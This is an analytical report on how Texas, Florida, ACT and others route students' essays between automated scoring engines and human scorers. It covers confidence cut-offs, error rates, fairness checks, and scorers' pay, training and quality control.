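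The essays that came back early were also easier to score. The agency acknowledges in a footnote that the data for refitting "consisted primarily of responses in which the two human raters agreed". The two readers' QWK averaged about 0.81 on the held-back essays, compared with 0.74 across the full random sample, but their rate of exact agreement differed by only two percentage points between the two sets. Large disagreements lower QWK the most, so the missing essays were probably those on which the readers were far apart and an expert had yet to decide.

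An engine fitted to essays like these has been trained on few difficult ones. The agency's later comparison used the full random sample, including difficult essays, and the engine still met every criterion. About an eighth of that sample had been used to fit the engine, which will have inflated the result slightly.

### How people score the essays they receive

Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score becomes the score of record. Two people read each essay chosen at random or for low confidence. If their scores for ideas are the same or one point apart, the agency adds them, so a 1 and a 2 become 3 out of 6. If the gap is larger, an expert scores the ideas and the agency doubles that score. The same rule applies to conventions. Supervisors also rescore a few essays to check the scorers, and a supervisor's score overrides the others.

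The engine did well on the random sample by the agency's criteria. Texas requires a QWK of at least 0.70 between the engine's total and the human total, and the lowest value for any essay was 0.81. But this test is fairly undemanding. In grade 10, the QWK for ideas was 0.87, yet the engine and the human readers gave the same total on only half of the essays and differed by two or more points out of six on 12.2 per cent.

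The engine looks better when single scores are compared. Eight essay questions with two-part scores give 16 comparisons, and in all of them the model fitted to the second reader matched that reader more often than the first reader did. The other model's results were mixed. So on ordinary essays, one model's scores were a better guide to a reader's scores than another trained reader's were. This supports the view that human scores are an unreliable standard for judging a machine, but it doesn't show that the engine is right, since it may have learned a bias the readers share.

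### The low-confidence essays were hard for people too

The technical report shows that the engine agreed with people much less often on the essays it flagged for low confidence. The two human readers also agreed less with each other on these essays. Their exact agreement was about 55 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent in the random sample, and their QWK was about 0.47, compared with about 0.74.

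QWK falls partly because flagged essays differ from those in the random sample. The random sample contains many obvious zeros, which readers agree on easily and which are rarely flagged. Flagged essays cluster in the middle of the scale, where the same amount of disagreement produces a lower QWK.

The readers did also make larger errors, though. On the standard assumption that each human score is a true score plus random error, the typical error in one reader's grade 10 ideas score was about a fifth larger on flagged essays. Adding two readers' scores cancels some of it. About 86 per cent of the variation in the combined human score was real on the random sample, against about 63 per cent on the flagged essays. (Both figures leave out the work of the experts, who settle the widest disagreements and should improve them somewhat.)

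Texas is therefore replacing an unreliable engine score with a human score that is less reliable than usual. It is not clear that this helps the pupil. Even on flagged essays, the model fitted to the second reader's scores matched them more often than the first reader's scores did in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

The best evidence that people improve these scores comes from the averages. On flagged English I essays, readers gave an average of 2.27 out of 4 for conventions, and the engine gave 1.83. Readers gave full marks to 18 per cent of these essays, and the engine to 1 per cent. In grade 4 the engine erred towards high scores, giving zero for ideas to 4 per cent of flagged essays, while readers gave zero to 18 per cent.

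This pattern probably comes from the way the engine combines its models. When their probabilities are spread over several scores, the most probable total tends to be in the middle of the scale, so the engine seldom gives a doubtful essay a very high or very low mark. Two human readers may be inconsistent about individual essays, but on average they agree closely about how many deserve full marks. Here, the human readings corrected a bias that would otherwise have affected the scores of tens of thousands of pupils.

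### What the cut-off misses

The agency concluded from the poor agreement on flagged essays that its confidence model was identifying essays that are difficult to score. That is true, but it doesn't show how many difficult essays the model missed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that number, for example, for the ideas score in grade 10.

The engine scored 409,947 grade 10 essays that had no condition code, of which 41,233 were in the random sample. If that sample is typical of the other 368,714, the engine's total and a human total would differ by two or more points on 12.2 per cent of them. The programme flagged 54,817 of the 368,714 for low confidence, and the rate among those was 21.6 per cent. The remaining differences of that size must be among the essays it did not flag.

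| Grade 10 essays outside the random sample | Essays | Gap of two or more points for ideas | Number with such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored essays | 368,714 | 12.2% | About 45,000 |
| Flagged for low confidence | 54,817 | 21.6% | About 11,800 |
| Not flagged | 313,897 | 10.6% | About 33,100 |

The confidence model flagged 15 per cent of the essays, and these contained 26 per cent of the large gaps. The same number of essays picked at random would have contained 15 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of the large gaps were in essays the model did not flag.

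Grade 10 is the worst case. By the same calculation, about half of the large gaps in grade 6 go unflagged. Across all eight essay questions, 63 per cent go unflagged, or about 157,000 essays.

The estimate depends on the random sample being representative, which is likely given its size and how it was selected. It also treats every unflagged essay as unread, although a few thousand of the grade 10 essays went to an expert because the earlier engine had given them a condition code, so people would have corrected some of the gaps. The agency could replace the estimate with a measurement by splitting its random sample into essays above and below the cut-off.

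The engine can differ from a human reader without being wrong, because human readers also differ from each other. Two readers of a grade 10 essay gave it the same rubric score for ideas 59.6 per cent of the time, with a QWK of 0.75. If a second pair of readers scored the same essays, the two pairs' totals would probably differ by two or more points on about one essay in seven, assuming independent errors and no expert to settle disagreements. That is slightly more often than the engine differed from people by that much. The 33,100 essays are best understood as ones where a human reading would have changed the ideas score by at least two points, though not always to a more accurate score.

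Two features of the confidence model may help to explain why it misses so many essays. The developers fit it to predict whether the two scores match exactly, so an essay on which the engine is likely to be off by one point can look just as doubtful as one on which it may be off by three. The model also adds the values for ideas and conventions, which can cancel each other out. An essay at −1.5 for ideas and +1.5 for conventions has a combined value of 0, which is average, so it would not be sent to a person.

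The cut-off is a percentile, so it also doesn't change with how well the engine scores. Large gaps on ideas were about one and a half times as common in grade 10 as in grade 7. Yet the programme flagged the smallest share of essays for low confidence in grade 10 (12.0 per cent) and the largest in grade 7 (24.3 per cent).

### Results for different groups of pupils

The agency also compared engine and human scores for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White pupils, for economically disadvantaged pupils, and for emergent bilingual pupils, who are still learning English. The engine met the criteria for every group on the essays. It failed only on a grade 10 short-answer question, where it did not agree with human scorers often enough for boys and for emergent bilingual pupils.

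There is little sign that the engine scored any group's essays lower than human readers did. The largest difference was in grade 3, where it gave White pupils lower scores for conventions than human readers did, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.15, which is at the limit. It also scored emergent bilingual pupils in that grade lower, with an SMD of 0.08. In grade 7, it scored emergent bilingual pupils slightly higher than human readers did.

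These comparisons leave out essays with a condition code, which excludes a larger share of emergent bilingual pupils than of other pupils. The English I random sample included 12,704 emergent bilingual pupils for one of the short answers but 10,117 for the essay, a drop of 20 per cent. For other pupils the drop was about 8 per cent. The agency sampled both questions at about the same rate, so condition codes must account for most of the difference, and most of those codes are automatic zeros.

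Emergent bilingual pupils in English I were thus probably more than twice as likely as their classmates to have their essays left out of the agency's fairness check. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone treated them unfairly, because pupils learning English may well write very little or copy from the passage, and a human scorer might give the same zero. The check also doesn't show whether the programme sends people the same share of low-confidence essays from each group.

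### Proposals to change the routing

The agency ended its report with several ideas for changing which answers people read. One is to stop sending people the answers with too many unfamiliar words, because experts almost always gave them zero. With the final engine, experts would have read about 65,000 fewer answers, most of them short. But going by the rounded percentages, about 70 of the roughly 5,600 essays in this group earned points for ideas, and those pupils would presumably have got zero instead.

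Another proposal is to give the essays with unusual scores to ordinary scorers. The agency's figures make this harder to justify, because among the coded essays, these are the ones on which human judgement varied most. Two ordinary scorers, with an expert to settle wide disagreements, might still score them well enough.

The agency also considered using only the final, refitted engine to decide which essays to send to people. That would considerably reduce the number of low-confidence essays, so people would score less than the promised 25 per cent of answers. To make up the difference, the agency could raise the confidence cut-off or enlarge the random sample.

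Raising the cut-off would probably correct more scores, since essays just above the current one should have large gaps more often than average. A larger random sample would add little to what the agency knows about the engine's accuracy, because the 12.2 per cent figure for grade 10, based on 41,233 essays, is already precise to within about 0.3 percentage points. A larger sample would also do little for the refit unless human scores came back faster, which the agency lists as a separate aim.

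It is difficult to tell which of these ideas Texas adopted. On 20 July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's online list of reports included studies of automated scoring for spring 2023 and spring 2024, but none for 2025 or 2026. The routing has changed in at least one way. According to *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, essays by pupils who fall one point short of a higher performance level have automatically gone to a person for rescoring since December 2025, starting with the high-school tests.

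## How other states and vendors choose essays for human scoring

A programme that routes essays by the engine's confidence must decide how many to send to people. A higher cut-off leaves fewer bad scores among the essays scored only by the engine, but it costs more, and each extra round of reading usually finds fewer errors than the one before. In Texas, people ended up scoring a little over a quarter of answers. Florida reached a similar figure with different rules. ACT, which runs the American college admissions test of the same name, still has a person read every essay.

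### The error-against-coverage curve

To see how a confidence cut-off affects the error rate, developers take essays that have both engine and human scores and rank them by the engine's confidence in its score. They remove the lowest-ranked essays a few at a time and recalculate the error rate among those that remain. They then plot that rate against coverage, the share of essays that the engine scores alone.

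Suppose an engine scores 1,000 essays and gets 100 of them badly wrong. Suppose also, optimistically, that human reviewers correct every bad score they see.

| Essays sent to people | Coverage | Bad scores left | Error rate among the rest | Extra readings per bad score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 100 | 90% | 70 | 7.8% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 80% | 50 | 6.3% | 5.0 |
| 300 | 70% | 36 | 5.1% | 7.1 |
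| 500 | 50% | 18 | 3.6% | 11.1 |

Reviewers find 30 bad scores in the first 100 readings. They find only 18 more when the number of readings rises from 300 to 500, so each of these takes more than three times as many readings to find.

The shape of the curve depends on how good the confidence values are. The error rate would stay at 10 per cent however many essays people read if the values were worthless, and would drop to zero after the first 100 if they were perfect. Real curves can be quite flat. By the earlier estimate for grade 10 in Texas, sending 15 per cent of the essays to human scorers lowered the rate of large gaps among the rest only from 12.2 to 10.6 per cent.

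Each programme has to choose its own point on the curve. It can set an acceptable error rate and pay for the human reading needed to meet it, or set a budget and accept the resulting error rate. Texas seems to start from the budget. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* says the aim of raising the state's cut-off would be to keep the human share at 25 per cent.

### Relative and absolute cut-offs

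A relative cut-off sends human scorers a set share of each group of essays, such as the tenth with the lowest confidence values, even if those values are high. An absolute cut-off sends them every essay below a fixed confidence value, so the number of essays can vary.

Measurement Incorporated uses a relative cut-off. Its engine scores answers in batches as pupils finish their tests over several weeks, and the company sends the answers with the least certain scores, about a tenth of each batch, to expert scorers. This gives the scorers a steady amount of work and lets the company return results before every pupil has finished.

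In 2025 the company's researchers checked how much the selection would change if they ranked all the answers to a question together. They used ten questions from grades 3 to 8, each with between 70,868 and 74,050 answers. The two selections overlapped by 91 to 98 per cent, depending on the question. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was between 0.90 and 0.98. Where the selections differed, the batch method tended to pick answers with slightly higher confidence.

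The researchers concluded that the batch method works well enough, and it probably does for spreading out the work. But a 91 per cent overlap still affects a fair number of pupils. On the grade 4 question with the lowest overlap, about 610 of the 6,796 flagged answers went to a person only because of their batch, and about as many missed a human reading for the same reason. Across all ten questions, each group contained roughly 3,200 answers.

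A more serious objection is that reviewing a fixed share of essays controls the workload but not how many bad scores remain. For example, one batch of 1,000 essays might have 50 bad scores and another 200. If people read the bottom 100 essays in each batch and find 30 per cent of its bad scores, 35 remain in the first batch and 140 in the second.

The 2025 study can't resolve this objection, because its "absolute" method also flagged a fixed share of answers, taken from the whole set instead of from each batch. Both methods flagged practically the same number of answers, so one of the study's statistical tests, which compared the number flagged only by one method with the number flagged only by the other, could hardly have found a difference. The study also did not compare the flagged answers with human scores, so it doesn't show how many errors either method caught. The researchers suggest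 checking both methods against expert judgement.

A true absolute cut-off would work better on the two invented batches, but only if the engine's confidence fell along with its accuracy. If it did not, a programme could use its random check sample to adjust the cut-off during testing, sending more essays to human scorers whenever the measured error rate passed a limit.

### Confidence values from language models

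Generative models add a further difficulty because there are several ways to get a confidence value from one. Developers can use the probability the model assigns to each score, have it score the same essay several times and count how often the results match, or prompt it to rate its own certainty. None of these methods compares the model's score with a human score. A model that overvalues length might give a long, empty essay the same high score ten times, so its confidence value would be high even though the score was wrong.

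Some of the better results come from short answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* cites one in which apparently no serious errors remained at around 50 per cent coverage. But a short answer usually has to contain a few specific facts, and a missing fact may be easier for a model to detect than a weak argument in an essay.

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* starts from an error limit, which directly addresses the objection to sending a fixed share of essays to human scorers. But if live essays differ from the trial essays used to set the confidence threshold, the error rate can exceed the limit without any change in the confidence values.

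### Florida's routing rules

Florida tests writing in grades 4 to 10 with one essay, which earns up to four points each for purpose and structure, development, and language. The test does not count towards graduation, according to the Florida Department of Education's *2025–26 B.E.S.T. Writing Fact Sheet* (2025), so the stakes for individual pupils are lower than in some states. Districts can query a score after results come out.

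Cambium's engine scored all 1,446,441 of Florida's essays in spring 2025. According to the Florida Department of Education's *Evidence of Reliability and Validity*, 25.8 per cent then went to human scorers: 4.7 per cent as a random sample, 2.4 per cent because of a condition code and 18.7 per cent for low confidence. As in Texas, the human scorers work independently of the engine's score, and their score becomes the score of record.

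The two states use the same vendor but treat unusual essays differently:

| What triggers the code | Texas, 2024 | Florida, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text mostly copied from the passage or question | Automatic zero | Expert reads it |
| Text mostly repeated | Automatic zero | Expert reads it |
| Too many unfamiliar words | Expert reads it | No human reading |
| Very short, blank, refused or mostly in Spanish | Automatic zero | No human reading |

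Florida's treatment of copying is safer for pupils, because a person will look at the essay of someone who quotes too much but adds a good paragraph. The limit is 85 per cent copied text in grades 4 to 6 and 80 per cent in higher grades. Florida also sends an expert any essay that earns 3 or 4 for development without citing the evidence its grade requires. This rule targets one way a fluent but empty essay could get an undeserved high score from an engine.

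Unfamiliar vocabulary is a more concerning case. The Florida Department of Education's 2023 presentation to school leaders, *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond*, listed "creative/unusual responses" among those that would go to people. By 2025, the code for unfamiliar words did not lead to a human reading. Judging by the Texas experts' scores, few pupils probably lose points, but a pupil who wrote something inventive in unusual words would depend on a successful query from the district.

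### Does Florida's cut-off follow the engine's accuracy?

Florida flags essays below the 25th percentile for confidence, but it expected to send only 20 per cent to people for this reason, and the actual share ranged from 17.3 to 20.5 per cent across grades. Part of the difference is because some essays get a condition code or fall into the random sample. The rest suggests that the developers took the percentiles from field-test essays and then kept them fixed. If so, the cut-off is a fixed level of confidence, and the share of essays below it can vary.

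An absolute cut-off should send more essays to human scorers where the engine does worse. The random sample allows a rough check of this. The last column below shows exact agreement between the engine and a human scorer, averaged over the three parts of the rubric.

| Grade | Sent for low confidence | Sent for any reason | Agreement on the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.4% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
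| 5 | 17.5% | 24.0% | 72.0% |
| 6 | 20.3% | 27.4% | 75.3% |
| 7 | 20.5% | 26.9% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 17.4% | 25.2% | 72.9% |
| 9 | 18.9% | 25.5% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 17.3% | 25.5% | 74.9% |

The engine agreed least with human scorers in grades 5 and 8, yet fewer low-confidence essays were sent to people in those grades than in grades 6 and 7, where agreement was higher. There is no sign here that the cut-off sent more essays to people where the engine was less accurate, though seven essay questions are too few to establish a pattern. Low agreement can also come from inconsistent human scoring, a plausible explanation in grade 8, where two people had agreed on only about 67 per cent of essays in the field test.

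Florida also differs from Texas in having only one person read each essay it sends for human scoring, which may matter more to pupils. In the field test, the QWK between two readers ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. Under the usual assumption that scoring errors are random, roughly a third of the variation in a single reader's scores was noise. Low-confidence essays are probably harder to score. If Florida's resemble the flagged essays in Texas, where the QWK between two readers was about 0.47, more than half of the variation in the replacement scores could be noise.

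Florida can't measure whether replacing the engine's score helps, because without second readings it doesn't know how well two scorers agree on the essays they receive. Second readings of even a few thousand low-confidence essays would be enough to find out.

### Scoring new questions

Most of the human reading behind Florida's scores took place before the live test. In a spring 2023 field test, pupils at a representative sample of schools answered 79 essay questions, and two scorers read each answer. The Florida Department of Education's *Annual Technical Report* puts the final sample at between 49,431 and 74,794 pupils per grade, or about 392,000 in all. This required nearly 800,000 human readings, about twice as many as on the live test in spring 2025. The field test will supply questions for years, so the number of field-test readings per live essay should keep falling.

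When the two scorers disagreed, even by one point, the programme settled on a final score and fitted the engine to that. On the essays held back for testing, the engine matched this final score 75 to 83 per cent of the time. On the live random sample in 2025, it matched the human score 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The engine may not have become worse, because the live comparison uses one person's score, which contains more error than a score settled between two.

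Florida's 2023 plan was to refit the engine to a mix of old and new essays if agreement fell too far. The new version would have to do well on two sets of unseen essays, one from the field test and one from live testing. The field-test set helps keep the engine's scoring consistent with the original reading of the rubric. If scorers had gradually become harsher, an engine that matched their new scores would do worse on the older essays.

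In 2024, New Hampshire introduced essay questions that asked for more kinds of writing, such as stories as well as persuasive essays, and Cambium's scoring engine had no scored examples of them. Gibson reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (New Hampshire Public Radio, March 2024) that people would score every essay in grades 3 to 8 for the first time in at least five years. In a normal year, people had scored between 15 and 25 per cent of the essays and the engine had scored the rest.

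New Hampshire officials expected the return to human scoring to last one year, after which the human scores would train the engine for later tests, so the change didn't reflect a loss of confidence in the engine. In effect, the state used its live test as the field test. This meant that a person read every pupil's essay that year and the state didn't need a separate trial. It also makes that year's scores harder to compare with those from the years before and after, since a rise or fall in the average could come partly from the change of scorer.

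### ACT keeps a person on every essay

ACT uses one general engine, CRASE, for all its essay questions instead of fitting an engine to each new one. CRASE gives one of an essay's two scores, and a person gives the other. ACT began using CRASE this way for international candidates in October 2022, and by December 2023 was also using it for state, district and national online testing.

A person and the engine each score the essay from 1 to 6 in four areas, such as organisation and language use. ACT adds the two scores in an area if they are equal or one point apart. If the gap is wider, another reader decides the result. This is contributory scoring with a one-point limit, so the engine's score counts as much as the person's on nearly every essay.

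Wood, Nam and Li (2026), in *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*, tested a new version of the engine. They fitted it to 8,862 essays on 16 questions and checked it on 5,128 essays on 11 other questions, all written in 2020 or 2021. The engine measures 39 features of each essay and predicts a decimal score. The developers choose the cutoffs for rounding it up or down so that the engine awards each score about as often as human scorers did.

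On the unseen questions, the engine's scores matched a human scorer's slightly more often than the two human scorers' matched each other. For ideas and analysis, the engine matched one scorer on 71.1 per cent of essays and the other on 71.6 per cent, while the two scorers matched on 68.0 per cent. The QWK was 0.85 between the engine and each scorer, and 0.83 between the two scorers. Results were similar in the other three areas.

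This is better evidence for an engine than the TOEFL comparison with an average of two people, because every comparison here is with a single reader. On these essays, CRASE's score predicted one reader's score slightly better than another reader's score did. The sample excluded essays that scorers had given condition codes, but these made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

Good agreement also means that essays rarely go to another reader under the limit. In each area, the engine and a scorer differed by more than one point on 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of essays and by exactly one point on 27 to 30 per cent. When they differ by one point, nobody reads the essay again, and the result is one point out of 12 higher or lower than it would be if a second reader had agreed with the first.

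The results were less consistent across questions. On three of the 11, the engine's average score in at least one area differed from the human average by more than ACT's limit of 0.15 standard deviations, and on one question the gap reached 0.27. These questions had only 105 to 185 essays each, so chance may explain some of this. If a gap exceeds the limit in live testing, ACT can have two people score every essay on the question. This is useful because an engine that scores a whole question badly could still report high confidence for every essay on it.

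### Off-topic and disturbing essays

Before CRASE scores an ACT essay, it checks for answers it may not be able to handle. Essays under 25 words go to two human scorers, since a single well-written sentence might otherwise get a high score for correct spelling and grammar. Essays in which at least a fifth of the characters are capitals also go to two human scorers, because the capitals interfere with the spelling and language checks.

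The new off-topic check uses a language model to turn the question and the essay into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The check marks an essay as off topic if the similarity is below 0.6, while a similarity above 0.9 suggests that the writer copied the question. At least two people score an essay flagged for either reason.

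These cut-offs are absolute, so people will have to read more essays when a group is difficult. They are based only on how closely an essay resembles the question, so a nonsense essay built around the question's keywords might well fall between 0.6 and 0.9. On the ACT, as on the GRE, a person would still read it.

A separate model flags writing that suggests harm to the writer, other people or property. A human scorer or test administrator reviews these essays and alerts whoever needs to know, because someone may need to act quickly whether or not the score is right. Florida handles such alerts entirely separately from scoring, with another Cambium system that scans everything pupils write, including their notes.

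ACT has published no accuracy figures for its off-topic or disturbing-content checks. Wood and colleagues also list confidence information among the engine's new functions but give no results or cut-off for it. ACT could use a second person instead of the engine only for essays where the engine's confidence is low, which would cost much less than having two people score every essay.

### New Jersey and the case for reading everything

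New Jersey expanded machine scoring in spring 2026 with two adaptive tests, in which the questions depend on the pupil's earlier answers. One is a high-school graduation test and the other covers grades 3 to 10. Cambium's engine scores essays and short answers on both. Cambium's contract with the state is worth $58.7 million over two years, according to World Journal's *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評*, a Chinese-language summary of NJ.com's reporting.

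The state's education department said it aimed to make scoring more accurate and would keep some human scorers. It is not clear how many essays they were expected to read. Cambium's programmes in New Hampshire, Florida and Texas have sent between 15 and 28 per cent of answers to human scorers, so a similar share is a reasonable guess.

Under the New Jersey plan, Cambium runs the engine and also provides and trains the people who score the flagged answers, so the company would employ the scorers whose work is used to judge its own engine. Florida brings in a second company, Data Recognition Corporation, to help approve the material used to check its scorers.

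Steve Beatty, president of the New Jersey Education Association, the state's main teachers' union, objected that pupils' writing styles vary too much to follow a fixed pattern, and said people should review the scores. Critics could also point to Massachusetts, where about 1,400 essays received wrong scores in 2025.

The argument about style is weaker than it sounds for ordinary essays. Human scorers disagree about style too, and on 17 of 21 comparisons in Florida, the engine matched a human scorer at least as often as two human scorers had matched each other in the field test. The argument is stronger for the rare pupil who writes well in an unexpected way. None of the routing rules identifies such writing, so a person will read that pupil's essay only if it has a low confidence value, receives an odd combination of scores or falls in the random sample.

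Having one person read each essay, as ACT does, would remove that dependence. Florida would have needed about 1.45 million human readings in spring 2025 instead of 373,000.

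## Who the human scorers are, and how they are paid, trained and checked

Most people who score essays for American state tests are temporary workers with a university degree. They work from home for a few months each spring, usually for a testing company under contract with the state. Scoring engines now handle much of what they used to read, and the essays that still reach them are harder to score, on average, than before. Their pay and training seem to have changed much less than the work has.

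### Seasonal work for graduates

Data Recognition Corporation, Measurement Incorporated and Pearson each require a bachelor's degree but no teaching experience in their job notices for scorers (*Test Scorer*, *Readers/Evaluators Needed to Score Student Responses* and *Professional Scorers*, respectively). By contrast, two other notices call for teachers. One, on the state job site Maine JobLink, is for scoring Pearson's teacher-licensing tests. The other, College Board's *Become an Advanced Placement AP Reader*, is for scoring exams that can earn school pupils university credit.

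| Employer | Work | Pay per hour | Date of notice | Teaching experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Recognition Corporation | School tests | $18 | Spring 2026 | Not required |
| Measurement Incorporated | School tests | $15 to $17 | Spring 2026 | Not required |
| Pearson | General scoring | $15, plus up to $150 a week | Undated, online in September 2025 | Preferred |
| Pearson | Teacher-licensing tests | $17.50 | May 2026 | Required |
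| College Board | Advanced Placement exams | $30 | Online in May 2026 | Required |

Cognia, another contractor, also offered $18 in 2025, according to its *Seasonal Assessment Scorers*. Scorers' pay is harder to find for Cambium and for ETS's GRE and TOEFL. ETS's *Scoring Job Opportunities* mentions part-time work on both tests but gives no hourly rate.

Pearson's bonus depends on daily and weekly performance. A scorer who worked 40 hours and earned the full bonus would make $18.75 an hour, about what Data Recognition Corporation pays.

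Scoring work is short-term. Data Recognition Corporation's *Test Scorer / Reader*, posted by a recruiter in February 2026, advertised an eight-week contract of 35 hours a week. Scorers could not change the schedule or miss a day in the first week, and the whole contract would have paid about $5,000 before tax. According to Measurement Incorporated's *Reader / Evaluator*, the company hires thousands of short-term scorers, mostly between March and June, and applicants must be willing to work in "a repetitive task situation".

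Dan DiMaggio, who had scored tests for three years, wrote in a 2010 essay for Monthly Review that the job usually paid $11 to $13 an hour. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so scorers now earn about the same in real terms, or slightly less.

Scoring was already moving out of offices by then. Gewertz's *Thousands of Scorers Take On the Common-Core Tests* (2015) reports that about three-quarters of Pearson's scorers on one large programme worked from home for the spring 2015 tests. The rest worked in scoring centres. GBH's *How Standardized Tests Are Scored* (2015) describes a reporter's visit to the largest, in San Antonio, where about 100 people were scoring in silence, two to a table. Data Recognition Corporation still had more than 4,600 scorers at eight centres in 2018, but its 2026 job notices are for remote work.

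### How many scorers have taught

Many scorers have taught, even where the employer doesn't require it. In 2015, 72 per cent of Pearson's scorers on the Common Core tests had at least a year of teaching experience, though only half were still teaching. Pearson counted any kind of teaching, including work outside ordinary schools.

In California, by contrast, only 10 per cent of the scorers hired by late April that year were teachers, although ETS, the state's contractor, offered certified teachers $20 an hour and everyone else $13. Teachers with full-time jobs may not want a second one in spring, during term. The Advanced Placement programme avoids most of that problem by scoring in June. It pays $30 an hour and had more than 30,000 readers at its latest session, all of them teachers or college faculty. ETS's *ADVANCED PLACEMENT® (AP®) SCORING* also lists graduate assistants who have taught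 a comparable course as eligible.

It isn't clear that state tests need teachers as scorers. Teachers know what to expect of a ten-year-old, which should help them score an awkward essay, but they may also apply their own standards instead of the test's. The testing companies emphasize training and ask scorers to set aside their personal views. But ETS wants subject teachers to score Praxis, its test for people entering teaching. In *PRAXIS II® Rater*, ETS asks for at least three years of full-time teaching in the subject.

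### From anchor papers to the qualifying set

Scorers train separately for each question, once educators have annotated the anchor papers. In Data Recognition Corporation's *Handscoring Requirements and Process*, the company describes what happens next:

1. A scoring director explains the rubric to the whole group and goes through a guide with several annotated examples of each score.
2. The trainees score one to three practice sets on their own. Each set usually has 10 to 20 answers that a committee of educators has already scored.
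3. The director compares the trainees' scores with the committee's and explains every answer.
4. The trainees score at least one qualifying set. Anyone who fails to reach the required accuracy by the end of training leaves the project without scoring a real answer.

Massachusetts adds a useful first step by having scorers answer the question themselves. They then work through a training pack and a qualifying pack, with two attempts to qualify, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* from the state's education department (DESE). They also need some college courses related to the subject, which is stricter than requiring a degree in any field.

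ETS usually allows two attempts as well, with more training in between. Some of its certification tests take eight hours, according to ETS's *Frequently Asked Questions About Online Rater Programs*.

Massachusetts doesn't give its pass mark in that description, and Data Recognition Corporation leaves the mark to each client. In 2015, scorers on the Smarter Balanced tests, one of the two sets of Common Core tests, had to keep matching the scores on pre-scored answers 70 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Most people qualified that year. Among those Pearson hired to score grade 3 maths, 85 per cent did.

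The number of answers in the qualifying set matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose scorers must match the pre-assigned scores on 70 per cent of the answers. The figures below are the chances of passing for a weak scorer, who would match 60 per cent in the long run, and a good one, who would match 80 per cent.

| Long-run accuracy | 10 answers, one attempt | 10 answers, two attempts | 20 answers, one attempt | 20 answers, two attempts |
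|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 62% | 25% | 44% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% | 91% | 99% |

A second attempt lets good scorers who were unlucky the first time pass, but with only ten answers, most weak scorers pass too. Doubling the set to twenty answers keeps out more weak scorers without failing more good ones. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that retraining has no effect. If it does work, some of the weak scorers who pass the second time will have improved enough to deserve it.

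Measurement Incorporated pays its normal rate for training. Ontario's testing agency, EQAO, pays a flat 50 Canadian dollars per training module, and only to people who complete the training, the practice test and the qualifying test.

### Hidden check papers and backreading

Scorers who pass the qualifying set can still lose the job during the season. Data Recognition Corporation mixes pre-scored answers in with the real ones, and scorers can't tell which are which. It also has two people independently score a random share of answers, and reports daily how often each scorer matches the others.

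Each team of eight to twelve scorers has a leader who checks a random selection of their work, a practice called backreading. If the leader disagrees with a score, the leader and the scorer discuss it and correct it where necessary. From time to time, the director gives the whole group another set of pre-scored answers to bring their scoring back to the same standard.

If a scorer proves inaccurate, the company retrains or removes that person, throws out their scores and has someone else score all the affected answers. This largely meets the test of correction.

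Pearson had similar checks in 2015. Two people read 10 per cent of answers, and supervisors talked to scorers who had become too harsh or too lenient. In Massachusetts, an engine now gives each essay in grades 3 to 8 its first score, and people read 10 per cent of those essays to check the engine. In grade 10, an engine and a person both score every essay, so the human work has changed much less.

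These checks are good at finding a scorer who is consistently wrong, but less good at finding one who isn't paying attention. DiMaggio wrote that he read printed news articles while he scored, yet kept up with the room's average speed and met the company's quality standards. This is one man's account, but if it's accurate, either he could score well while reading or the standards were too low to reveal that he was scoring badly.

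A calculation suggests how accurate scorers are in practice. Suppose two scorers each give the correct score to 80 per cent of essays, one point too many to 10 per cent and one point too few to 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 per cent of the essays, both too high on 1 per cent and both too low on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 66 per cent.

On the random sample in Texas, scorers agreed about 67 per cent of the time, so a typical scorer may well be right about four times in five. That accuracy would have been acceptable under the 2015 standards. The estimate could be too high, though, because two scorers who share a bias will agree more often without being more accurate.

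### How many minutes each essay gets

Pearson set its expected speeds in 2015 from its past experience of scoring:

| Type of answer | Answers per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 maths | 50 to 80 | 45 to 72 seconds |
| Grades 3 and 4 English | 20 to 40 | 1.5 to 3 minutes |
| High-school English | 18 to 19 | A little over 3 minutes |

Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 500-word essay. At Pearson's scoring speed for high-school essays, that leaves just over a minute to choose the scores. The scorer can read the essay properly once and decide, but has little time to return to the rubric or reread a difficult paragraph.

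DiMaggio claimed that each scorer read hundreds of papers a day and probably spent about a minute on a pupil's writing. He was writing about several tests and didn't say how long the answers were, so both accounts may be right. A minute would be short even for a 250-word essay.

When he scored from home, DiMaggio earned 30 to 70 cents a paper. At 30 cents, a scorer has to finish 40 papers an hour to make $12. Taking twice as long over each paper halves the pay, which gives scorers a reason to hurry. He also recalled getting automated warnings that he was scoring too fast, while Pearson urged scorers on its website to log in and score as much as possible because the project was behind.

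Hourly pay with a speed target is similar to pay per answer. In 2015 Pearson started its scorers at $12 an hour, which came to between 30 and 67 cents an answer at the expected speeds for English, almost exactly the range DiMaggio had reported. The main advantage of hourly pay is that a scorer can spend five minutes on one hard essay and make up the time on easier ones.

Current speed targets are less clear. In one notice, Pearson requires its scorers to meet "rate and quality management standards". Its *Professional Scorer* notice, online in September 2024, also mentions productivity targets, but neither notice gives a number.

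Ontario's testing agency, EQAO, still pays by the batch, at 30 Canadian dollars for about an hour's work, so slower scorers earn less per hour. But it also pays a bonus for accuracy on pre-scored answers, and its rules for online scoring allow it to retrain and retest anyone whose accuracy falls too low. This seems better than paying by the batch alone, because scorers who rush can also lose money.

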